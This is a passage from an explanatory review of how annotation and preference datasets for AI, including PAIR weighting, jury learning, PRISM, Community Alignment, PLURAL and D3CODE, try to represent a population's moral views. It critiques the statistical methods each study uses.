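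PAIR multiplies the post-stratification weights by a constant and rounds each result to a whole number, which is the number of times the label appears in the training data. For groups A and B, multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4. Each group A label then appears once and each group B label four times, so the training data contains 80 labels from each group. Without the constant, rounding would give one copy of each group A label and two or three of each group B label, so group B would make up 33% or 43% of the training data instead of half.

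The 160 labels still come from 100 answers, and Kish's effective sample size is still 64. Copying changes how much each answer affects the model, as a weight in the training formula would, but adds no new opinions from group B.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on simulated annotators. For each of the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on task layouts, they calculated the share of 12 annotators who had called it offensive. They then invented a population divided equally between two types of people. Compared with the original annotators, type A was less likely to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, both by the same fixed number of percentage points. The researchers varied this offset from 5 to 30 points and drew random labels for each type.

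They built four training sets from these labels. The last column of the table gives the expected share of "offensive" labels, with a 20-point offset, for a tweet that split the original annotators evenly.

| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | 40% |
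| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The team trained the language model RoBERTa on 2,000 tweets from each set, used 500 for development and tested it on the other 500, averaging the results over five training runs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probability of "offensive" and the share of annotators who had used that label. They also measured F1, a score for yes-or-no predictions that is higher when a model finds more of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags fewer others.

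For offensive language, models trained on PAIR-adjusted labels had a calibration error close to that of models trained on representative labels, whatever the offset. Models trained on unbalanced labels had a larger error, which grew as the two types moved further apart. F1 scores barely differed between the four training sets, but all fell as the offset increased.

F1 did not reveal the problem because, even at the largest offset, the unbalanced pools lower a tweet's expected share of "offensive" labels by only 10 or 15 points. A tweet that 80% of the population finds offensive still gets a clear majority, so its yes-or-no label stays the same. Only tweets close to an even split change labels. A developer who checks only the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions could therefore train on a badly skewed pool without noticing, and the model's probabilities would misstate how many people object.

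PAIR did not clearly improve results for hate speech, which annotators reported much less often than offensive language. Calibration results were erratic, and for offsets between 10 and 20 points, the models trained on representative labels had the worst average calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the label's rarity combined with the simulation's design.

The calibration measure may also have contributed. Suppose 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and the offset is 20 points. Type A's share falls to zero, since it can't be negative, and type B's rises to 25%, so the simulated population's share is 12.5%. But the published formula compares the model's prediction with the original 5%. A model that correctly learned the population's share would therefore appear worse calibrated than one trained on the nine-label unbalanced pool, where the expected share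 is 8.3%.

The results improved when the team repeated the training and testing using only contested tweets, which 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labelled as hate speech. The shares for these tweets could move in both directions. Models trained on representative and PAIR-adjusted labels did about equally well, and better than the others on both measures. This is encouraging for moral annotation, where the contested items are the ones of interest. However, there were only 360 contested tweets, and the researchers describe the improvement only as signs of a difference.

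Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators don't fall into two uniform types. They drew each simulated dataset only once, so some of the results may reflect chance, and they tested only yes-or-no labels. PAIR also requires reliable population figures and annotators who report their traits truthfully, but people sometimes misreport them to qualify for paid work. They advise starting with social science research on which traits affect both who becomes an annotator and how people label. Matching on a trait that affects only one of these does not remove bias.

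The simulation also guarantees the condition that failed in the modified example with groups A and B. The simulated type B annotators are a random draw from all type B people, and only type affects both who is in the pool and how they answer. The experiment therefore shows that a valid correction can remain effective after training, but not whether the weights for real annotators are valid.

### Weighting real raters

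Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried weighting with real people in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' answers and gave details about themselves. The 1,394 raters came from many countries, and the researchers wanted to weight their preferences to represent a cross-section of US adults.

The weights come from sortition, the kind of lottery used to select members of a citizens' assembly. The lottery draws panels of 145 raters that match the US population to within about 10% on seven traits, including age, education and religion. As in raking, the targets apply to each trait separately. Raters with scarce combinations of traits have a higher chance of selection, and that chance becomes the rater's weight. The team compared three Llama models, trained on the weighted preferences of all raters, the unweighted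 preferences of all raters, and the preferences of a single panel drawn from the lottery.

To compare the models, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), where 50% would mean no difference. The single-panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

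Sana and colleagues attribute both results to a representative pool, but this is hard to accept for the larger one, because they also prove that the weighted training objective equals the average of the single-panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The two methods therefore give each kind of rater the same influence on average, so demographic representation alone can't explain why one did so much better. The team trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The model trained on it also went through its much smaller dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training to allow for this, but they did not try a second panel.

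Even the two-point gain from weighting may have come partly or wholly from equalising the raters' influence, rather than from the demographic weights. The weighted method first gave each rater the same total influence, however many comparisons they had supplied, and then applied the demographic weights. The unweighted method did neither, so raters who supplied more comparisons counted for more.

The raters also don't match the target population. Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US group, and another 27 were from the UK. The method lets a British retiree fill a place meant for an American one, which is reasonable only if the two would give similar ratings. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise to keep the pool large enough.

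### Jury learning: choosing whose labels count

PAIR and sortition weights both use a population as their standard. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose the standard. They argue that when groups have irreconcilable views about a label, any classifier will favor some groups' views over others', and a majority vote favors the largest group's even though nobody decided that it should. They don't think predicting the distribution of labels solves this, because "40% of annotators would call this toxic" doesn't specify who those people are or what a moderator should do.

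In jury learning, the developer describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. A model predicts how individual annotators in the dataset would label a new comment. The software then fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 different juries and uses the median jury's verdict. The interface also shows how often juries of the same composition would disagree, how each juror compares with others in their group, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

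The difficult part is predicting what one person would say about a comment that nobody has labelled. Gordon and colleagues borrowed the solution from the recommendation systems that predict whether a viewer will like a film. Their model combines three sets of numbers, known as embeddings:

- one for the comment's text, from a language model trained on tweets;
- one for each group an annotator belongs to, learned from everybody in the group;
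- one for the individual annotator, which captures how they differ from their groups.

A neural network learns how the three interact, so that it can pick up, say, a particular annotator's unusual tolerance for political insults.

The training data consisted of 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, with 17,280 annotators in total. The baseline was a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment, regardless of who is judging it. The table shows the average size of the errors, in points on the toxicity scale.

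| What the model had to predict | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| The rating of a juror on a moderator's chosen jury | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| The average rating of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The standard classifier, trained on everyone's labels, also predicted Black annotators' views much less accurately than Asian annotators' views, with average errors of 1.12 and 0.83 respectively. Jury learning, which models annotators individually, removed most of this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

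An annotator's groups alone were much less useful for prediction. A version of the model without the individual embeddings had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61. This suggests that the predicted rating for a Black woman's seat on the jury depends a good deal on which Black woman fills it. Drawing 100 juries makes the verdict depend less on that choice.

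To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries of 16. The proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original pool, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they were aiming for diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments had targeted.

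Replacing the standard classifier with one of these juries changed, on average, 13.6% of the verdicts from "toxic" to "not toxic" or the reverse. The comments whose verdicts changed were more divisive than the rest. Pairs of annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

However, the comparison changed both the composition of the jury and the model making the predictions. A jury with the same composition as the original pool would presumably also have reversed some verdicts, because the jury model was more accurate. The 13.6% therefore can't be read as the effect of a more diverse jury. Running the jury model with the pool's own composition would have separated the two effects.

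### A matched pool and a chosen jury

In the example of the mother and her son, a jury of six people from group A and six from group B would cast an average of 6.6 votes for "wrong". The median jury would cast seven, so the verdict would be "wrong". With three people from group A and nine from group B, the average would fall to 5.1 votes and the verdict would be "not wrong". The developer can therefore change the verdict by reallocating seats, even if every annotator's opinion stays the same.

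PAIR is meant to leave no such choice once the developer has settled on a population and the traits to match. If group B is half of the population, its labels should count for half, and anyone can check this against a census. That check doesn't apply to a chosen jury, because the jury isn't meant to match the population. Gordon and colleagues suggest, for example, that women should fill more of the seats when a comment concerns women's issues. That may be a good policy for an online forum, but it has to be justified on grounds of fairness, expertise or who bears the harm, and the resulting distribution no longer describes what the public thinks.

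The methods therefore suit different purposes. A developer who wants to know how a country divides over the mother's conduct needs a matched pool. A developer moderating a forum for parents of teenagers might reasonably choose a jury of parents, since the toxicity dataset recorded which annotators were parents. A jury can also imitate a matched pool if the developer gives each group seats in proportion to its share of the population, although with twelve seats the proportions can only be rough.

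Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a group on purpose or seat racist jurors without realising it, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try out alternatives. Publication would at least show whose views the developer chose to count, which is usually hidden when a convenience sample decides by majority vote.

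Both methods are limited by who is in the pool. Every juror has already labelled items in the dataset, so if group B's recruited members say "wrong" more often than the rest of group B, the jurors from group B will too. The software does not allow a jury to include more people of one description than the dataset contains. This prevents one person from representing many, but it leaves small groups without a seat until somebody recruits more of their members.

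### Sending human labels where a model errs most

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found it unreliable to fill such gaps by having a language model answer on behalf of the missing people. They told GPT-5.2 to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments as a person with a given age, gender and education would. Its estimates for people aged 50 and over were off by an average of 28 percentage points.

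Their alternative, perspective-driven inference, keeps the model's labels but corrects them with a small number of human ones. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

average model label + average of (human label − model label)

where the first average covers all the items and the second covers only those with a human label. If the model rates comments half a point too high for older people, the second term subtracts half a point. This type of correction already existed for tasks with one right answer. Mehrotra and colleagues apply it to each group separately, and they change how the developer spends the budget for human labels.

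The researchers first collect human labels from randomly chosen annotators on randomly chosen items. They use these labels to train a second, simpler model to identify which demographic groups the language model predicts worst, then collect more of the next batch from those groups. They update the predictions after each batch. Because this over-samples some groups, they weight each human label by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the extra labels don't distort the estimate.

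Mehrotra and colleagues compared targeted allocation with spreading the human labels evenly at random, using a budget of 200 labels out of about 1,000 and averaging over 20 trials. Each cell of the table gives the figure for random allocation first, then the one for targeted allocation. Errors are in percentage points.

| Task and worst-predicted group | Human labels for that group | Error for that group | Average error over the groups compared |
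|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 9.2 and 12.2 | 13.6 and 11.2 | 6.4 and 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 21.6 and 25.8 | 5.6 and 5.2 | 3.9 and 6.0 |
| Sarcasm, Black raters | 22.9 and 31.7 | 8.7 and 8.2 | 8.6 and 9.5 |

Targeting reduced the error for the worst-predicted group on all three tasks, though only slightly on two of them, and it raised the average error. On offensiveness, the error for people over 50 fell by 0.4 points, while the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve estimates for groups that a model predicts badly, not as a better method overall. A developer has to decide whether that improvement justifies larger errors for other groups.

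The method also needs the model's errors to differ between groups. On two other datasets, about irony and hate speech, the language model was about equally wrong across groups, so the researchers expected no benefit and did not run the full method. They suggest checking the first random batch for these differences before choosing how to allocate the rest.

These errors all measure distance from the group's average in the full dataset. An estimate can therefore exactly match the views of the older people on Prolific who labelled these comments and still be wrong about older people in general. To describe a whole population, a developer would also have to weight each group's estimate by its share of the population and combine them, which is post-stratification again.

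Still, new labels from an under-represented group can make an estimate more precise, which reweighting cannot. Suppose a developer with a budget of 100 labels for the mother's case collects 50 from each group instead of 80 from group A and 20 from group B. The estimate is 55% either way, but its standard error falls from 5.6 to 4.3 points because group B's half of the result now comes from 50 people instead of 20. If the recruited members of group B are unlike the rest of the group, though, the estimate will be just as far from the population's 50% as before.

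## Recruiting annotators to match a population in PRISM and Community Alignment

Developers can also try to recruit a mix of annotators that matches the population before labeling begins. How well this works depends on how people in each group come to take part.

To get a probability sample, a researcher might draw 2,000 addresses at random from a national register, then one adult at random from each household. Every adult at a listed address then has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. Members of group B who would call the mother's conduct "wrong" are no more likely to be drawn than members who would not, so if everyone drawn takes part, the sample differs from the population only by chance. In practice many people refuse, so the sample is still partly self-selected.

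To build a quota-matched sample, a researcher recruits volunteers, usually from an online panel, and stops admitting members of each group once that group has filled its share. Group B then has the right number of members in the sample, but they are still the ones who chose to volunteer. In the earlier example, group B's recruited members said "wrong" more often than the rest of the group, so quotas would give the same 55% as weighting. A probability sample with full participation would give about 50%, the population's figure.

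Researchers call both probability samples and quota-matched samples "representative," so it helps to check which traits they matched and how they recruited participants.

### How accurate opt-in panels are after matching

Survey researchers can measure the error that remains after matching when an official figure exists. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), the Pew Research Center put the same questions to three opt-in panels, whose members had signed up themselves, and three probability-based panels, whose members were recruited by random sampling. Pew weighted all six samples to match the adult population, then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, such as the share of adults who smoke. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability-based samples by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in samples were off by an average of about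 11 points.

An earlier Pew study by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared several ways of adjusting opt-in samples, including matching. Even the best left most of the bias in place. The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the statistical method, and adding political traits to the usual demographic ones helped.

Most of these benchmarks are facts about people's lives. No official record shows how many Americans think a mother may read her son's messages, so nobody can check a panel's error on that question the same way. The error could be larger or smaller than 5.8 points, but 5.8 points is small compared with the effect of adding an equal-treatment option to Bigman and Gray's question about saving women or men.

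### PRISM's participants

PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues reweighted, was an attempt to recruit a wider range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries and joined through Prolific in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and views, then held about six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

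Kirk and colleagues call their US and UK samples "census-representative" because they used quotas to match simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The quota service was available only for those two countries and guaranteed a match only with at least 300 people per country. The guarantee covers those three traits but not opinions. Even a random sample of 300 has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points on an evenly divided question. When the researchers compared their samples with recent census data, they still found some skew, which they could only partly correct.

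Elsewhere, PRISM ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of participants. Without these quotas, Europe and North America, where most of Prolific's other workers live, would have dominated. But the studies covered only a few countries in most regions, so a result for "Africa" describes Prolific users in a few African countries.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), a reanalysis of the survey, describes the participants as "English-speaking crowdworkers". Kirk and colleagues had already listed this as a limitation of the original dataset, which Hale also worked on. All the participants used the internet, worked for pay on one platform and chose this task. Requiring fluent English excludes few people in the United States, but in a country where English is a second language, it probably favors educated people with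 more exposure to foreign media, which a gender quota does not correct.

PRISM also can't show how opinion divides on a particular item, because participants wrote their own messages and only one person rated each set of answers. Some messages were nearly identical, including a cluster Kirk and colleagues found in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. They report that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same. But each participant saw answers from a random selection of models, so these fourteen people were not all rating the same texts.

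### How the choice of participants changes the best model

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test whether different people would rank the models differently. To rank the models, they imagined somebody who moves from model to model, going more often to models that participants rated higher than the current one. A model's score is the share of time this person would spend on it in the long run.

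Restricting the ratings to one group changed the models' places in the overall ranking. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement must be chance. Random draws of 100 people from the whole pool gave unstable scores, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. These are also the largest movements among 21 models and several groups, and the largest of many noisy differences will look large even if the groups have the same preferences.

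Groups also differed in what they discussed. Women and non-binary participants asked about gender more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A group might therefore rank a model highly because of what its members like to discuss. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using only participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people still chose their own topics.

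Their other experiment is closer to a decision a developer might face. They drew a panel at random from the US sample and chose the model that the panel rated highest on average. They then measured how satisfied the whole US sample would be with that model, and how satisfied the sample's non-male, non-white and under-45 members would be. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the full sample, and with panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

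Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels of 100 men also did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. The mixed panels were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

All-white panels were an exception. They appeared to do better than mixed panels for the US sample as a whole, but worse for its non-white members. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of a population is white, and its white and non-white members give two models these average ratings.

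| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| White members (70%) | 80 | 75 |
| Non-white members (30%) | 60 | 70 |
| Whole population | 74 | 73.5 |

A large all-white panel will nearly always pick X. A mixed panel sees almost no difference between the models, so it will pick Y nearly half the time. The all-white panel therefore gives the population a slightly higher average but leaves the non-white members ten points worse off. Whether a matched panel is better depends on whether the developer cares only about the average.

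Even the model that US participants chose most often had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best among those they saw.

The experiment compares a quota-matched sample with narrower subsets of that sample. Everyone in it was a Prolific user, so the results can't be used to estimate how far the full sample's preferences are from those of Americans in general. The researchers also drew the panels from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction they measured. A mixed panel of 100 is a sizeable part of that group, an advantage it would not have if it were choosing for millions of strangers.

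### Why Community Alignment's subsets are "balanced"

Recruiting a representative sample for Community Alignment was harder than Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest. They call finding more representative samples "a relatively straightforward problem to solve" compared with deciding what a model should be aligned to and how.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset Meta gathered in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, an annotator picked the best of four answers, with instructions to rely on their own opinion and not on what the company might value. Unlike PRISM, the dataset includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers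 can calculate a label distribution for each of these prompts, though ten labels give only a rough estimate.

Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. They gave the recruiting company target figures, but the people it invited did not all take part:

- Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and many needed help by video call.
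- In India, 69% of the annotators were men.
- France, Italy and India have little or no official data on ethnicity, so the team used substitutes such as immigration status in France and nationality in Italy.
- All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked their written explanations had to be able to read them. This probably made it harder to find people with less education.

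The team ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then used an algorithm designed for choosing citizens' assemblies to select 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets. Every category was within five percentage points of its target except people over 55 in France and Italy, who were within ten. The team could not balance the sample by education.

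| US annotators | All 672 | Balanced subset of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 and over | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| Some or all of a graduate degree | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Secondary education at most | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Left-leaning | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Right-leaning | 16.8% | 14.5% |

Balancing increased the shares of older and Hispanic annotators, hardly changed education levels, and made the group slightly more left-leaning. About four in ten annotators in the balanced subset had at least started a graduate degree, while about one in seven American adults has one. Only 18% of the subset were 55 or over, compared with more than a third of American adults. The subset still counts as balanced by age because the target was users of generative AI.

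Zhang and colleagues therefore call these subsets "balanced" and warn readers not to treat them as fully representative. They point out that the subsets match the population on the same three traits as the PRISM samples that Kirk and colleagues call representative. The difference in wording does not reflect a difference in method, so a developer who chose PRISM only because its samples are called "representative" would be misled.

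### What the national survey found

Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "nationally representative" only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match national figures for age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race. YouGov's panels are made up of people who signed up to answer surveys, so this is still a quota-matched sample, but it matches more traits and is meant to represent all adults.

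The survey tested whether the answers people prefer vary more than the answers language models give. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom." Most concerned one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. For each request, participants chose between an answer at each end of a dimension, a balanced answer, and a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers gave traditional or survival answers a score of 0, balanced answers 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression answers 1, then averaged each person's scores.

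In every country, the average scores were close to "balanced", but many people leaned towards each combination of values. People differed far more within countries than between them. When the 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they almost always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores matched only 41% of people's preferences. They counted a person as matched if that person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension.

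The spread among people is partly noise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests. About 14 of those concerned these dimensions, or seven per dimension if the dimensions were equally common. Someone who picked randomly among the three scored answers would have an average with a standard deviation of about 0.15 (0.41/√7), so a population of such people would look varied even if their values did not differ. The models' averages cover all the requests, so they would vary less in any case. The main analysis also dropped every case where a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer, and those choices may have been the closest to the models' own answers.

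The more important result, though, is that the models' averages sit towards one corner, which noise would not cause. This matters when collecting labels because annotators can only choose from the answers they are shown, and recruiting a better sample of annotators does not change those answers. When the researchers sampled four ordinary answers to a request, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. If all four answers to a grieving person are secular, a religious annotator has to pick a secular one, and the label shows only which secular answer they preferred. The Moral Machine had the same problem when it offered no way to treat people equally.

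As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the figures to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers. They call the method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

To test how the variety of answers affects training, the researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in annotator that always chose the more traditional answer, and trained a small Llama model on those choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It rated the trained model's answer as more traditional 56% of the time when the options had been PRISM's own answers, and 81% of the time when they had been more varied. The stand-in annotator had the same values in both cases, so the difference came from the options. Community Alignment uses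 the varied answers.

### PLURAL: real respondents and invented scenarios

Quotas can't reach people who never join an online platform. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, avoid recruiting annotators. They object that more than 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the United States or the United Kingdom, and that Community Alignment covers only a few countries outside the West. Their dataset starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

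This is a large improvement in sampling. Trained interviewers questioned respondents face to face, in widely spoken local languages, and most of the national surveys used some form of probability sampling. The respondents include people who speak no English, have never used a chatbot and would never label data for money.

Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national sample by sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. For each respondent and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's demographic details and answers, and it wrote five scenarios, each with one reply the respondent would be expected to prefer and one they would not. The researchers used another prompt to expand the replies into the style of a chatbot. This produced about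 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

| Source of preferences | People | Traits matched | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's US and UK samples | 473, as Zhang and colleagues count them | Age, gender, ethnicity | Answers to their own messages |
| Community Alignment's balanced subsets | 2,215 | Age, gender, ethnicity | Answers to shared and personal prompts |
| The YouGov survey | 15,000 | Age, gender, education, region, race (US) | Prepared answers to shared prompts |
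| PLURAL | 2,000 | Sex, age, education | Survey questions only |

As the last cell shows, PLURAL lacks respondents' own answers about the specific cases it labels. Suppose a Brazilian respondent told an interviewer that children should learn obedience. The language model might turn this into a mother asking whether she should read her teenage son's messages, with "yes" as the preferred reply. But the respondent may value obedience and also think that teenagers deserve privacy. Nobody asked her about the messages, so the label is the model's guess about what she would say. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

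There is also less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests, because each respondent's single set of opinions accounts for about 250 of them. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, 100 people were enough to match a country's demographics closely, but that is too few to estimate its opinions closely. A random sample of 100 has a standard error of five percentage points on an evenly divided question. Generating more scenarios from the same people would not reduce this error, but the researchers could reduce it by adding respondents from the survey.

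They did check how much of the survey's information the synthetic comparisons kept. Using data from five countries, a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from their survey answers and 78.0% of the time from their synthetic comparisons (guessing would score 20%). Respondents within a country also remained about as different from one another as they were in the survey, so the process did not reduce them to a single national stereotype. These results are weaker evidence that the comparisons record each person's values correctly, because the language model knew the respondents' demographics and may have added local details that revealed the country.

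A comparison with another synthetic dataset suggests that the survey answers do contribute something. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on comparisons written for invented personas and another on the same number of comparisons from PLURAL. They then measured each model's distance from India's scores in GLOBE, an older study of cultural values. Training on the invented personas reduced this distance by 7.0%, and training on PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%. However, GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, so a model that matches the scores more closely does not necessarily match the Indian public more closely.

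The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. These evaluators chose the PLURAL-trained model over the original model 66% of the time, with clear preferences in India and Japan but not in Brazil. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the preference was clear only in India. The project had started with a careful sample of the public, but these evaluators were a convenience sample of Prolific users, mostly young and male, and they judged what is typical of their compatriots rather than giving their own views.

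Training lost much of the benefit of the sampling. The models trained for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries' GLOBE profiles. A different training method kept 30%, so the first method had lost some of the variation in the data.

### The missing comparison of samples

The most direct way to test what matching achieves would be to give the same moral items, in the same layout, to a convenience sample, a quota-matched sample and a probability sample. No published experiment seems to do this, or even to compare the first two. Bigman and Gray's quota-matched participants answered different questions from the Moral Machine's visitors, and PRISM drew its all-male and all-white panels from within a matched sample.

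Community Alignment would allow part of the comparison. For prompts that many annotators share, a researcher could check whether the balanced subset's label distribution differs from the full pool's. This would measure the effect of changing the mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Because the same company recruited everyone, it would not measure how annotators differ from people of the same age, gender and ethnicity who don't do this kind of work.

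A full comparison would be expensive. On an evenly divided item, a study would need about 1,600 people per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two samples. Ten labels per item, or even a few hundred, would be too few to detect an error of the size Pew found in opt-in panels.

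## Whether matching demographics captures moral views

Weights and quotas work if, within each demographic group, the people who take part answer on average like those who do not. If everyone in a group agreed, any member could stand in for the rest. The more the members differ, the more it matters which of them signed up. A developer who plans to match annotators on demographics therefore needs to know how much of the variation in moral views lies within demographic groups rather than between them.

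### Moral concerns and offensiveness in 21 countries

Most datasets that describe their annotators record traits such as age and sex but not what they value. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recorded both. It recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries through an online panel and grouped the countries into eight regions, with more than 500 people in each. In each region, at most 60% of participants could be men, at most 60% could be women, and at most 60% could be aged 18 to 30. At least 15% were meant to be 50 or over, but people that age were hard to recruit, and they made up only 10% of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa. These loose limits did not match the sample to any national population, and all participants had to read and write English well.

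Each person rated 35 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. The annotators then completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far they agree with 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". Their answers give a score from 1 to 5 for each of six concerns:

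- **Care:** avoiding physical and emotional harm to others.
- **Equality:** equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- **Proportionality:** rewards in line with merit or contribution.
- **Loyalty:** cooperating with one's own group and competing with others.
- **Authority:** deference to legitimate authorities and defence of tradition.
- **Purity:** avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same annotators, estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest came from the comments and from noise. Differences between people in the same country therefore made up more than nine-tenths of the variance that the model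 attributed to annotators and where they lived.

Average ratings differed by region, from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries) to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 4. These differences largely remained after controlling for age, gender or socio-economic status, so balancing a pool by age and gender would not make up for recruiting it in the wrong region. Giving half of the annotators a definition of extreme offensiveness narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

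The pool may understate how much countries differ, because online panel members who are fluent in English are probably more alike across countries than other people in those countries are. The low ratings from China may also be partly due to an unusual group of recruits, more than two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50.

### How much moral concerns add

Moral concerns might explain some of the variation that nationality doesn't. Davani and colleagues found that two of the six concerns, Care and Purity, helped to explain why regions differed. Within a country, someone whose Care score was one point above the national average gave ratings about 0.14 points higher, and for Purity the difference was 0.05 points. Davani and colleagues emphasise that a country's average Care score had no significant effect of its own. But the estimate for that effect was 0.27, larger than the within-country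 estimate, and 21 countries are too few to measure it precisely.

The individual effects are statistically clear but small. In the four regions for which the paper gives figures, the variance of the ratings averaged about 1.8. Individual differences made up 39.5% of the variance overall, which would be about 0.7 of that 1.8. If people's Care scores typically varied by a full point around the national average, Care would account for about 0.02 (0.14²) of the 0.7, or roughly 3%. Some of that 3% may reflect how people use rating scales rather than their moral views, because a person who habitually picks the top of any scale will score high on Care and also rate more comments as offensive.

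The *D3CODE* paper also sorted annotators into six clusters by their questionnaire scores. No cluster coincided with a region, though people from the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere and Sub-Saharan Africa made up most of the cluster that agreed most strongly with all the statements. For each cluster and each region, Davani and colleagues divided the members' agreement with each other by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means the members agreed with each other more than with everyone else.

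Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster, whose members gave little weight to Purity, had the highest ratio of all, 1.46. Another cluster, made up of people who agreed least with the statements, had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other and evidently didn't share an alternative to the statements they rejected.

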